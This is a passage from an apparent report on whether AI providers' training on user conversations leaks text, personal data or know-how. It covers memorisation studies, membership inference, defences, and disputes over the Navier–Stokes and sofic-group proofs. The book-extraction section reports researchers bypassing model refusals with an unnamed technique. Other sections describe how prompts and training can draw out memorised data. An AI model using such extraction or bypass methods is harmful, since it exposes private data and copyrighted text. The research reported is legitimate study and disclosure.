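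Both judges accepted the remaining risk, without finding that the logs were anonymous, because the logs would go to lawyers and experts who had no reason to identify anyone and whom the court could punish for misusing the data. That is reasonable for a supervised review, even though masking that failed in one conversation in a thousand would leave identifiers in 20,000 of them. Their reasoning offers less support to a provider that masks chats for its own training, because no judge controls who reads those chats or how long they are kept. OpenAI's argument about private material that names nobody also applies to training, because the same masking leaves that material in the text.

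## Can a model give back what it was trained on?

A provider that masks names before training still trains on the rest of the conversation. If the trained model could reproduce that text, any of its users might be able to see the adhesive notes or Ana's question. Researchers have studied this risk closely for web text and published books, but much less for conversations.

### Memorisation and extraction

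*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights store that text in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the text. Only memorised text can be extracted, but a model may have memorised text that nobody has managed to extract. If the adhesive plant tried and failed to extract its notes from a model, the notes could still be stored in the weights.

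Researchers usually measure memorisation through extraction. In the standard test, they take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it reproduces the other 50 (about 37 words) exactly. A much shorter match is weak evidence of memorisation, because a good model will produce many common phrases without having stored any particular document.

Repetition increases the risk because each appearance of a passage shifts the weights towards reproducing it. Unusual content is also at risk. A model can predict an ordinary sentence from patterns it has learned elsewhere, but it can reproduce an account number only by storing it, because no pattern predicts the digits.

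Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested several of these factors in *Hubble*. They trained models with one billion and eight billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, inserting book passages, made-up biographies and chats up to 256 times each. Memorisation rose with the number of copies, and the larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a passage. Training on five times as much other text weakened the effect. The models forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and memorised text from the last quarter better than text spread throughout.

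Providers mostly use conversations in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which come after pre-training and use far less data. Wei and colleagues did not test those stages, but if their results carry over, conversations are at more risk there than in pre-training.

#### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can store by training them on random data. Such data contain no patterns, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have stored them. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per weight, so a model with ten times as many weights can store about ten times as much. The exact figure is unsettled, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on another family of models and got about 0.8 bits.

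Even at 3.6 bits per weight, the eight-billion-weight Hubble model can hold only 29 billion bits, or about 0.06 bits for each of its 500 billion training tokens, so it cannot store most of its training data. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they reach capacity and then rely more on general patterns.

Fine-tuning leaves more room to store each document. Developers often fine-tune by training a small add-on set of weights, called an adapter, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that one adapter stored at least two bits per weight. At that rate, an adapter with ten million weights could hold 2.5 megabytes, or several hundred pages of plain text, so the engineer's two pages would easily fit.

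### Web text and books

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that outsiders could query a language model and recover hundreds of exact training passages, some of them rare and sensitive, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and others recovered training passages from ChatGPT with a simple trick that made it stop behaving like a chatbot. The longest exact passage they recovered was just over 4,000 characters.

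*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) went further, testing four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a known technique to bypass their safeguards. To rule out coincidence, they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

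| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run with different settings. GPT-4.1 stopped complying at the end of the first chapter, which shows that its safeguards worked better in this test but not that it had memorised less. The team also chose mostly books that another model was known to have memorised heavily. Even so, most of their attempts on the 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. The first step failed on all four models for one romance novel and for the control, a novel published after the models were trained.

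The researchers reported their findings to the four providers in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app, though the researchers do not say whether their report was the reason. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

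#### Text that resurfaces after more training

A model that refuses to recite a text may recite it after further training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some of an author's books and then prompting them with plot summaries of others. By its measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

Cooper, a lead author of the study of the four commercial models, rejects that figure. The measure counts matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the detailed summaries may give away the wording. The experiment also lacked a control using books the models had never seen. Cooper does accept that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction and that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text, but disputes how much.

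Reinforcement learning can have the same effect on personal data. Investigators made public the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and many models have seen them. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, asked three models for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees, leaving out any address that someone could guess from the name. They then trained the models on about 1,000 trivia questions that contained no email addresses, and asked again. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate rose from 15.5% to 37%. None of the models produced any of the 100 invented addresses used as a control, so they were recalling the real ones.

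The model's refusal rate and general test scores barely changed, so ordinary release checks would not have caught the difference. A provider that tests a model for leaks and then keeps training it, as Cursor does several times a day, would need to repeat the test.

### Conversations and fine-tuning data

A famous book appears in training data many times, in whole copies and in quotations. Most conversations appear once, so the results for books are a poor guide to how often a model would reproduce a chat. Direct evidence on conversations is limited, and none of the experiments used a provider's real chat logs.

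The closest study is Furukawa and Oprea (2026), *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, assigned them to invented people, and extended each into a longer conversation in which the person asked for help with a task that needed personal details, such as editing an email to a doctor. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on these conversations. An attacker who knew only a person's name then had the model rank possible answers to questions such as where that person lived.

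For the medical conversations, the right email address was among the top 50 guesses 16% of the time, up from 8% before fine-tuning, and the right city 16% of the time, up from 11%. The model almost never reproduced dates of birth. Fine-tuning Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, had a similar effect, raising the rate for email addresses from 5% to 13%. Larger models leaked more. When the attacker also knew the person's symptoms and had five guesses, fine-tuning raised the rate for email addresses by about 14 points in a model with 14 billion weights but had no effect in one with three billion.

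These rates are low for an attacker who wants one person's address, and the attack needs the probabilities behind the model's answers, which a chat app does not show. The experiment also favoured the attacker, because the researchers reused each invented person across conversations and made sure the personal details appeared in the assistant's replies. Fine-tuning normally trains a model to predict the replies and uses the user's messages only as context. A date of birth that the chatbot copies into a draft letter is therefore probably more exposed than one the user mentions in passing.

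Bots that take bookings and similar requests can leak more training data. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) reports that up to 67% of the values, such as phone numbers, that attackers extracted from a fine-tuned bot were real training data. For complete records of customers' requests, the figure was at most 26%. When attackers already had part of a record, the figures reached 100% for single values and over 70% for complete records in the best case.

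In *Hubble*, the inserted chats came with usernames. For chats inserted 64 times, the best model, given a description of someone's personality and ten usernames, picked the right username 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The models did little better than chance when asked which personality belonged to a username.

#### Exact words and near copies

Exact matching can miss most of what a model gives back. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied OLMo 2, whose developer publishes its training data. They prompted the model to generate whole exchanges on its own and compared these with the fine-tuning data. Comparing by spelling found almost no copies, while comparing by meaning found at least ten times as many, including a maths problem that matched a training example except for some of its multiple-choice options.

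The same team found that a model trained by reinforcement learning could reproduce its training questions word for word. This was unexpected, since reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not directly train a model to repeat the questions. A model fine-tuned on the recovered material did about as well on most tests as one fine-tuned on the original data. This data consisted mostly of exercises, many closely resembling other training material. The method does not work directly on closed models such as ChatGPT.

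### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference asks a narrower question than extraction, namely whether a model saw a particular text in training. Suppose the adhesive plant wants to know this about its notes. The strongest tests work as follows:

1. Build many reference models similar to the suspect one. Train each on a random half of a large collection that includes the notes, so that about half the models have seen them.
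2. Measure how well each reference model predicts the notes, token by token.
3. Separate the scores of the models that saw the notes from the scores of those that did not.
4. Measure the suspect model's score and see which group it fits better.

The last step uses a ratio:

probability of the score if the model saw the notes / probability of the score if it did not

A ratio well above one suggests that the notes were in the training data. Tests that need less compute skip the reference models and check only whether the suspect model predicts the notes unusually well. These tests are less reliable, because a model may also predict a text well when the text is ordinary.

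In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to measure how well these attacks detect whether a text was in a model's training data. They scored the attack by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random text that was not used. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. On models of up to one billion weights, trained in the usual way with a single pass through the data, the attack scored between 0.55 and 0.70. Giving a small model two passes through half as much data raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74.

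Repetition made an even larger difference in *Hubble*, where Wei and colleagues used the less compute-intensive tests on the eight-billion-weight model. The tests scored 0.52 to 0.57 for biographies the model had seen once, about 0.9 for those it had seen 16 times, and almost perfectly for those it had seen 64 times.

A single document leaves only a weak signal in a very large model because the model saw it once among billions of others. Its effect on the score is smaller than the natural differences between texts, so the two groups of scores overlap. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers have responded by testing whole datasets, which adds up many faint signals. Nobody outside a large laboratory could afford to train a hundred copies of a leading model. These obstacles limit the method's value as evidence that a provider broke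 a promise.

The kind of training matters too. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) hid 64 test problems among 640 prompts used for reinforcement learning and found a far weaker trace than ordinary fine-tuning left.

A weak result in a membership test does not mean that a text is safe from extraction. Hayes and colleagues found no link between membership test results and extraction.

### Defences and what they cost

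**Deduplication** removes repeated text before training. It takes little compute and targets repetition, the strongest known cause of memorisation. However, developers sometimes repeat good sources on purpose, as Google did with up to seven copies of some documents in the data for its Gemma 2 models. Deduplication can also miss reworded copies. When Wei and colleagues put differently worded versions of the same biography in the training data, the model still learned the personal details. When the biography was repeated many times, an attacker who knew only the name did better against this model than against one trained on exact copies. If twenty engineers at the adhesive plant each described the same fault in their own words, deduplication would probably keep all twenty versions.

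**Output filters** check answers as the model produces them and block any that copy protected text. Google's filter interrupted some of the attempts to extract books from Gemini, but the researchers found settings that avoided it. Filters that look for exact copies also miss lightly altered ones, and *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) shows that these can be much more common. To block private inputs such as the adhesive notes, a provider would have to keep a copy or a fingerprint of them to compare answers with. Filters also leave the weights unchanged, so they offer no protection if the provider releases the model for download.

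**Differentially private training** limits memorisation in the model's weights. For each training example, the developer calculates how the weights would change to fit it, and shrinks that change if it exceeds a fixed size. The developer then combines the changes from a large batch and adds random noise. The size limit keeps any one example from having much influence, and the noise hides what remains.

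Google's VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, is the main public example of a language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Leaving δ aside, including one unit of text can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e², or about 7.4. The researchers tested about a million training passages and found no memorisation, although they found some in every ordinary Gemma model they tested.

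The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is weaker protection than covering a whole document or all of a person's data. Repeated sequences count separately, so the factor for a document that appeared seven times could reach e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. For a conversation spread over three sequences, it would be about 400.

The privacy protection also made the model much worse. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI.

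| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, one billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers estimated the gap at roughly five years of progress. Performance on factual questions suffered most, as one would expect if a model has to store facts to answer them. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes a related trade-off between privacy and hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things as fact.

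A provider worried only about customer inputs could pre-train a model normally and add noise only when training on conversations. This would protect the conversations, though the VaultGemma team warns against calling such a model private because its web data would have no protection. However, Furukawa and Oprea cite earlier work in which private fine-tuning badly damaged quality at the settings needed to protect personal details.

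### What masking changes

Masking helps most if it comes before training, because a model cannot learn Ana's name from a text that no longer contains it. It helps less if the provider trains on the original conversations and gives masked copies to reviewers or outside researchers. Furukawa and Oprea found that someone with a masked copy could sometimes recover the missing details from a model trained on the original. For the medical conversations, the right city was among the top 50 guesses 23% of the time, compared with 8% before fine-tuning.

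Even when masking comes before training, the model still trains on any address the filter misses. Furukawa and Oprea ran a widely used masking tool on their conversations, and it missed nearly half the locations. It also mislabeled some medicine doses as dates of birth. A model trained on the masked text left placeholders in about a third of the medical replies that needed personal details.

The model could also reproduce distinctive passages that masking leaves in, such as the account of why the adhesive fails. A competitor who guessed how the account began might get the model to continue it. The evidence suggests this is unlikely for notes that one engineer pasted once. It becomes more likely if colleagues paste the same document, if the provider trains on the data several times, or if the model is large. Masking can even turn near-duplicates into exact ones, since a standard letter sent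 to fifty patients becomes fifty identical texts once the names are gone.

A passage that a model reproduces from its training data can identify someone even without names. If the model reproduced the pricing clause from the consultant's supply contract with the client's name masked, a rival supplier could probably tell whose prices they were. When a provider claims that its model is anonymous, the EDPB considers how likely it is that such passages can be recovered.

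## Expertise can pass into a model without any name attached

A model can also learn from a customer's text without repeating it. If training on the adhesive engineer's notes made the model slightly more likely to reach the right diagnosis, a rival plant with the same fault might get a better answer, even if nobody could extract a sentence of the notes. The rival would then benefit from the first plant's know-how.

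### What the law protects

Several bodies of law protect parts of what the engineer pasted, but none of them covers know-how as such.

| Body of law | What it protects | In the engineer's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Information relating to an identifiable living person | The colleague's name and email address |
| Copyright | The wording of a text, but not the ideas or methods in it | The sentences, but not the reason the batches fail |
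| Trade secrets | Information that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and reasonably protected | The reason the batches fail, if the plant has guarded it |

Trade secret law comes closest to protecting this expertise, and its conditions are nearly the same in the United States and the EU. The information must not be generally known to people in the trade or easy for them to find out. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it, such as limiting access and having suppliers sign confidentiality agreements. Much know-how fails one of these conditions. An experienced operator's feel for when a batch looks wrong may be valuable, but if nobody has written it down, the plant would struggle to show what the secret is.

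Chatbots mainly affect the condition about reasonable measures. A plant that gives its staff a business workspace, where the provider owes a duty of confidence, can argue that it shared the method as it would with any contractor. Its argument is weaker if it has done nothing to stop staff from routinely pasting the method into personal accounts whose terms permit training and human review.

Even a valid trade secret gives limited protection. The law forbids obtaining a secret by improper means or using it in breach of a duty, but it allows independent discovery. A rival that gets a good diagnosis from a chatbot has no reason to suspect where it came from and has probably done nothing wrong. The plant would have to pursue the engineer or the provider, and the provider could point to terms in which the engineer gave permission.

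### The manufacturer's warning signs

*Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026) describes a hypothetical manufacturer that lets an AI vendor use twenty years of failure records, quality reports, manuals and troubleshooting guides. The vendor removes employees' names, customer identifiers and equipment serial numbers before using the material to improve its system. Brown, who writes about technology law, argues that this may solve the privacy problem but not the commercial one.

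A competitor would gain little from knowing exactly when a particular machine failed, but far more from knowing that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history tends to come three weeks before a failure. Finding that pattern requires comparing many records, which is still possible after the names and serial numbers are removed.

Some documents state such lessons directly, and Brown gives two examples. A company's ontology classifies things and the relationships between them, such as types of failure, their causes and the repairs that worked. A canonical document sets out what the company currently believes to be true, such as an approved method and its known exceptions. Neither needs to mention a person, and both save a reader years of trial and error.

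Brown calls the resulting risk a "knowledge leak". The vendor's shared system gets better at recognising the problems that the manufacturer had learned to recognise, even though the competitor never receives a file. Ordinary confidentiality clauses don't address this risk well, because they control who holds a document and when they must delete it. Once the vendor has trained the system on the records, it can return or delete every copy and still keep what the system learned. Brown therefore suggests that customers negotiate over what the system may learn as well as who owns the data.

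The no-training clause in OpenAI's business agreement protects expertise fairly well, because it covers all customer content and forbids using it to improve the services. A clause that permits training on "de-identified" content gives Brown's manufacturer almost no protection, since the valuable part of its records doesn't identify anyone.

### The argument and its weak points

Brown's example depends on four claims:

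1. Customers' inputs contain methods.
2. Training can teach a model a method from those inputs.
3. The provider offers the trained model to the customers' competitors, or uses it to compete with the customers.
4. De-identification removes information about people and leaves methods in place.

If all four are true, a provider can keep every promise it makes about de-identification and still pass a customer's expertise to rivals.

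#### Do the inputs contain methods?

Many conversations contain know-how, particularly when people use a chatbot for coding, analysis or research. Most probably don't contain anything a competitor would pay for, just as most of the feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied offered little that would help other users. But providers choose which conversations to train on, and a long session in which an expert corrects the model on a hard problem is more useful than a request for a recipe. Know-how could therefore make up a much larger share of the training data than of the chats.

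#### Can a model learn a method from them?

This is the weakest part of the argument. The memorisation experiments measured whether models repeated text or personal details, not whether they could apply a method to a new case. Wei and colleagues' work with reworded biographies suggests that a lesson can survive changes of wording, but a person's birthplace is much simpler to learn than a way of diagnosing adhesive.

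The same experiments suggest that a text that appears only once in the training data usually has very little effect on the model. A secret known to one engineer and pasted once into a chatbot is therefore fairly safe, and a method is most exposed when many inputs contain it. Twenty years of failure records might contain the manufacturer's warning pattern hundreds of times, and a department using the same chatbot might describe it every week.

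It is also difficult to measure how much any set of inputs contributed. In principle, the influence of a set of inputs S on a task is:

influence = P(a model trained with S completes the task) − P(a model trained without S completes it)

Estimating one customer's influence means training the model twice, with and without that customer's data, and giving both versions the task many times. Suppose each version succeeds about half the time. With 100 attempts each, the standard error of the difference, a measure of the variation due to chance, is √(0.5/100), or about seven percentage points. A real influence of two points would be too small to distinguish from chance. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 5,000 attempts for each version, and this ignores the chance differences between two training runs on identical data. Providers have little reason to spend that much to find out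 which customer helped.

#### Does the model reach competitors?

A general model trained on a customer's method makes that method available to competitors, since anyone can subscribe. The method stays with the customer if the provider trains a version only for them, as OpenAI promises when businesses pay for fine-tuning. In some fields the provider also competes with its customers, as mathematicians discovered in 2026.

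Providers can answer that pooling knowledge is good for almost everyone. Each manufacturer gives up some exclusive knowledge and gains from what the others have learned, and if the warning signs concern a dangerous machine, spreading them may save lives. Human consultants also carry lessons from one client to the next and are not expected to forget them. But a consultant serves a few clients at a time and usually owes each of them confidentiality, whereas a provider can give the lesson to millions of users at once. The company with the best methods also contributes the most and gains the least, which weakens its reason to develop better ones.

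#### Does de-identification leave methods alone?

De-identification almost always leaves a customer's expertise in the data, because the legal definitions of de-identified data all concern people. IPsoft's terms go further and require that the data not identify the customer either, but hiding a manufacturer's name doesn't hide its warning pattern. The strongest defences against re-identification replace true details with false ones. Applying them to a method would damage it and make the data useless for training.

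Differential privacy is a partial exception. It would protect a method that appeared in a single record, but the protection weakens as more records repeat the method, which is when a model is most likely to learn it.

The four claims support the conclusion that training on de-identified inputs can transfer know-how and that de-identification does very little to prevent it. They do not show how often this happens. A competitor's success is poor evidence of such a transfer, because people who face the same problem often find the same solution.

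### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 two mathematicians asked OpenAI whether it had trained its models on their unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent most of a year collaborating, as a personal project, on the equations of fluid motion. They wanted to show that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowing up. They used several AI models in the work, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

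By 22 August, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The proof allowed a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. They held back the result while trying to make it readable. The larger target was the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether solutions to those equations always stay smooth.

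On 1 September, OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the institute's prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes their response. They set groups of AI agents, running on an unreleased model, to work on every open prize problem and some easier ones. About 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes, gave the agents the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. On 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began, a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Such a proof is one of the accepted ways to settle the problem.

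OpenAI contacted the pair on 6 September and offered to announce the results together. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions where the pair had put all their drafts, or could look at them. According to his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI's staff said that the model did not look up user data, and they did not answer when he asked again about training. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* also reports an allegation that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck pushed to leave Alpöge off the author list because Alpöge works for a rival. Buckmaster published the pair's results late on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own about twelve hours later.

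#### What OpenAI denied

The first version of OpenAI's post contains two statements about the pair's data. One is that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". This is about whether a person or agent opened the pair's sessions during the project. It would be true even if OpenAI had earlier trained on all of them, because a model uses what is in its weights without looking anything up.

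In its other statement, about training, OpenAI called it unlikely that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models, but said it "cannot rule out" the possibility. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage with its links, and the words "improve our models" lead to OpenAI's page about training on users' content. The statement suggests that OpenAI had not traced Buckmaster and Alpöge's data when it published. It is not an admission, since OpenAI could say the same of almost anyone who uses a personal account with the training setting on. De-identification also doesn't address the complaint, because the pair were worried about their proof, which would be just as useful to a rival without their names.

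On the evening of 9 September, OpenAI gave the New York Times a much firmer statement, which Smithsonian Magazine also quotes. The company called it "impossible" that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months" had affected the system, through training or otherwise. OpenAI revised its post on 10 September. According to Chavez, the new version cites an internal review and rules out any effect of Buckmaster's prompts, "including through training".

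In two days, then, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out an influence to calling one impossible. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because they cover different things:

| | First post, 8 September | Statement to the New York Times, 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose use | Buckmaster's and Alpöge's | Buckmaster's |
| Which products | Any OpenAI product | Codex |
| Which period | No limit | The last two months |
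| Influence through training | Unlikely, but possible | Impossible |

The two months include August, when the pair got their main results, so the later statement excludes the most damaging possibility. It does not cover the earlier months of the project or anything Alpöge typed. A processing delay could plausibly explain the limit. OpenAI began training the unreleased model on 28 August, so if conversations take more than two months to be stored, filtered and selected, recent ones could not have reached it. If the conversations were excluded because Buckmaster had turned training off, OpenAI would not have needed a time limit, unless the setting changed during the project.

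#### How much the similarity proves

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, while its Euler proof used a completely different one. Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models."

The similarity can be weighed in the same way as a membership test, by comparing how likely it would be in each case:

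P(similar method if the model trained on the sessions) / P(similar method if it did not)

The ratio is lower than it would be if the method existed only in the pair's drafts, because both teams built on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published, as Quanta Magazine explains. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and the company assigned separate groups to each of the four official versions of the problem, two of which allow an outside force. The agents were therefore fairly likely to find a similar method without the sessions. Buckmaster's best reply is that hardly anyone else was using a smooth outside force to attack the problem, which makes the match somewhat more surprising.

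No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the sessions, and Popular AI (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*. Buckmaster has said, "I do not know whether our data was used," and accuses nobody of using it. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to obtain the Euler result with an outside force. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on Columbia University's mathematics site, urges mathematicians to demand documentation of the agents, training data and prompts behind the proof, since outsiders cannot inspect them.

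#### What the rumour did

The rumour that the pair had solved a prize problem is the best-documented link between their work and OpenAI's, and it had nothing to do with training. OpenAI states that it began its effort after hearing the rumour, and Axios quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The rumour was wrong, but it led OpenAI to redirect millions of dollars' worth of computing.

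This makes economic sense, because an attempt is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt costs $5 million and success is worth $50 million. A 5% chance of success doesn't justify the attempt but a 20% chance does, and a report that somebody else has just succeeded could easily raise an estimate from 5% to 20%. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents searching for it. Chavez argues that knowing where the mathematicians were looking was worth almost as much as what they found.

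No terms of service would have prevented this, because a no-training clause stops a provider from learning from a customer's inputs but can't stop its staff from hearing gossip at a conference. The natural response is for researchers to keep promising ideas secret, and *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they have more reason to do so if a laboratory can spend tens of millions of dollars to develop those ideas first. It also reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter accusing AI laboratories of threatening mathematicians' intellectual work, partly because of the risk of plagiarism.

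### Andreas Thom's question

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Dresden University of Technology, had a similar worry about an earlier result. On 1 August OpenAI announced that its Astra model had settled ten open problems, including whether a non-sofic group exists. A group is an algebraic structure that can describe symmetries, and it is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can approximate any finite part of it as closely as we like. Astra constructed the first known non-sofic group. OpenAI acknowledged that the proof drew heavily on published work by Thom and Gábor Kun, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a summary of a report by The Verge.

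Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom wrote to Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke, to ask whether the conversations had been part of the training data or accessible to the model while it worked. Sellke replied in one line that they had not.

After reading OpenAI's first Navier–Stokes post, Thom decided that this answer could have covered only direct access, since the company had just distinguished between looking up a user's data and training on it. He called the reply "plainly dishonest" and asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for it. That is a harsh judgement of one line in an email, as Sellke may have checked or may have meant to cover both access and training. But Thom had asked about both, and a categorical answer about training requires knowing which conversations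 went into which models.

Thom turned off model training in ChatGPT on 29 June, but the setting applies only to new conversations, so earlier chats could still have been eligible for training. OpenAI's later denial to the New York Times concerned another person and a period that began in July. If OpenAI limited that denial to two months because of the delay before chats are used in training, the same reasoning would not rule out the use of conversations from the spring.

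Thom was also surprised that Astra used his approach, because most specialists expected a solution to come from quantum games, a different line of work. But as with Navier–Stokes, the approach was already in print, and a model that tries many approaches will sometimes succeed with an unfashionable one. Thom does not claim to have proof. OpenAI had not replied publicly by 10 September.

Thom's complaint identifies the problem with de-identification more precisely than Buckmaster's does. Removing a name, he says, "does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea" (quoted in The CyberSec Guru, *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?*). In a small field the idea may also identify its author, since only a handful of people could have had it. Even with his name removed, a record of Thom's chats could therefore identify him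 and reveal his methods.

### Spirit Airlines' records

Nobody can show that a transfer took place in either mathematical dispute, but Google's attempt to buy the records of Spirit Airlines involves an open sale. The American airline stopped flying in May 2026 and continued selling its assets through a bankruptcy court. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google won an auction for Spirit's de-identified business data on 14 August with a bid of $10 million. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, made the backup bid of $7.5 million.

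The sale covers roughly 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, as well as spreadsheets, calendars and software, according to Fortune (2026). Google told Fortune that the data could help improve its products and AI models. Airways reports that the records also cover flight operations, pricing and maintenance, which makes them comparable to the files of Brown's manufacturer. Even if Google had bought only the messages, it would be paying less than two cents for each.

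The protections in Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines data cover personal information. The sale excludes 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50 million loyalty programme records, according to George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026). Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out* (2026) reports that a court-appointed ombudsman will oversee the removal of identifying details before Google receives any data. Google has also agreed never to re-identify the data intentionally, and to bind anyone who buys access from it to the same terms. These promises resemble California's conditions for deidentified data, but they are less reassuring because Google chose and paid the company that does the anonymising, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*.

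The flight attendants' union objected that data without names could still show which crew bases filed grievances, how small groups performed in training, and "what employees said to one another about management, staffing, or their union" (quoted in Gizmodo). Even if no message could be traced to one attendant, an employer or supplier might learn how a union's members organise and what they are prepared to accept. The union asked the court to exclude all flight attendants' information.

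The court postponed the approval hearing from 19 August to 9 September, according to ch-aviation (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, has since filed a brief supporting the flight attendants. EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, from 6 November, quotes its general counsel, who doubts that anonymising the records can fully remove the privacy problem. It is unclear whether the court has approved the sale.

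Spirit has little reason to guard its know-how because it no longer competes with anyone. It is selling its expertise knowingly and for money, unlike a user who never found the training setting. If Google trains on the maintenance and pricing records, other airlines may benefit, including Ryanair. The Next Web reports that two days before the auction, Google's cloud business signed a five-year partnership with Ryanair that covers maintenance scheduling.

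Much of the records' value comes from the judgement of mechanics, schedulers and crew, who wrote them for their employer and will not receive any of the $10 million for doing so. Trade secret law generally treats such records as the company's, but leaves workers free to use their general skills elsewhere. A mechanic looking for a new job may find those skills worth less if a model has learned them from the mechanic's own messages.

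## How European data protection law treats training on inputs

The GDPR protects personal data, not know-how, so it would not help a mechanic whose skills a model learns. For inputs that relate to identifiable people, it sets conditions that a contract cannot waive. A provider that trains on a European user's chats needs a legal basis and a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected them. If the chats mention matters such as health, it also needs a special exception. It must be able to prove to a regulator that it meets these conditions.

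### Whose data, and whose decision

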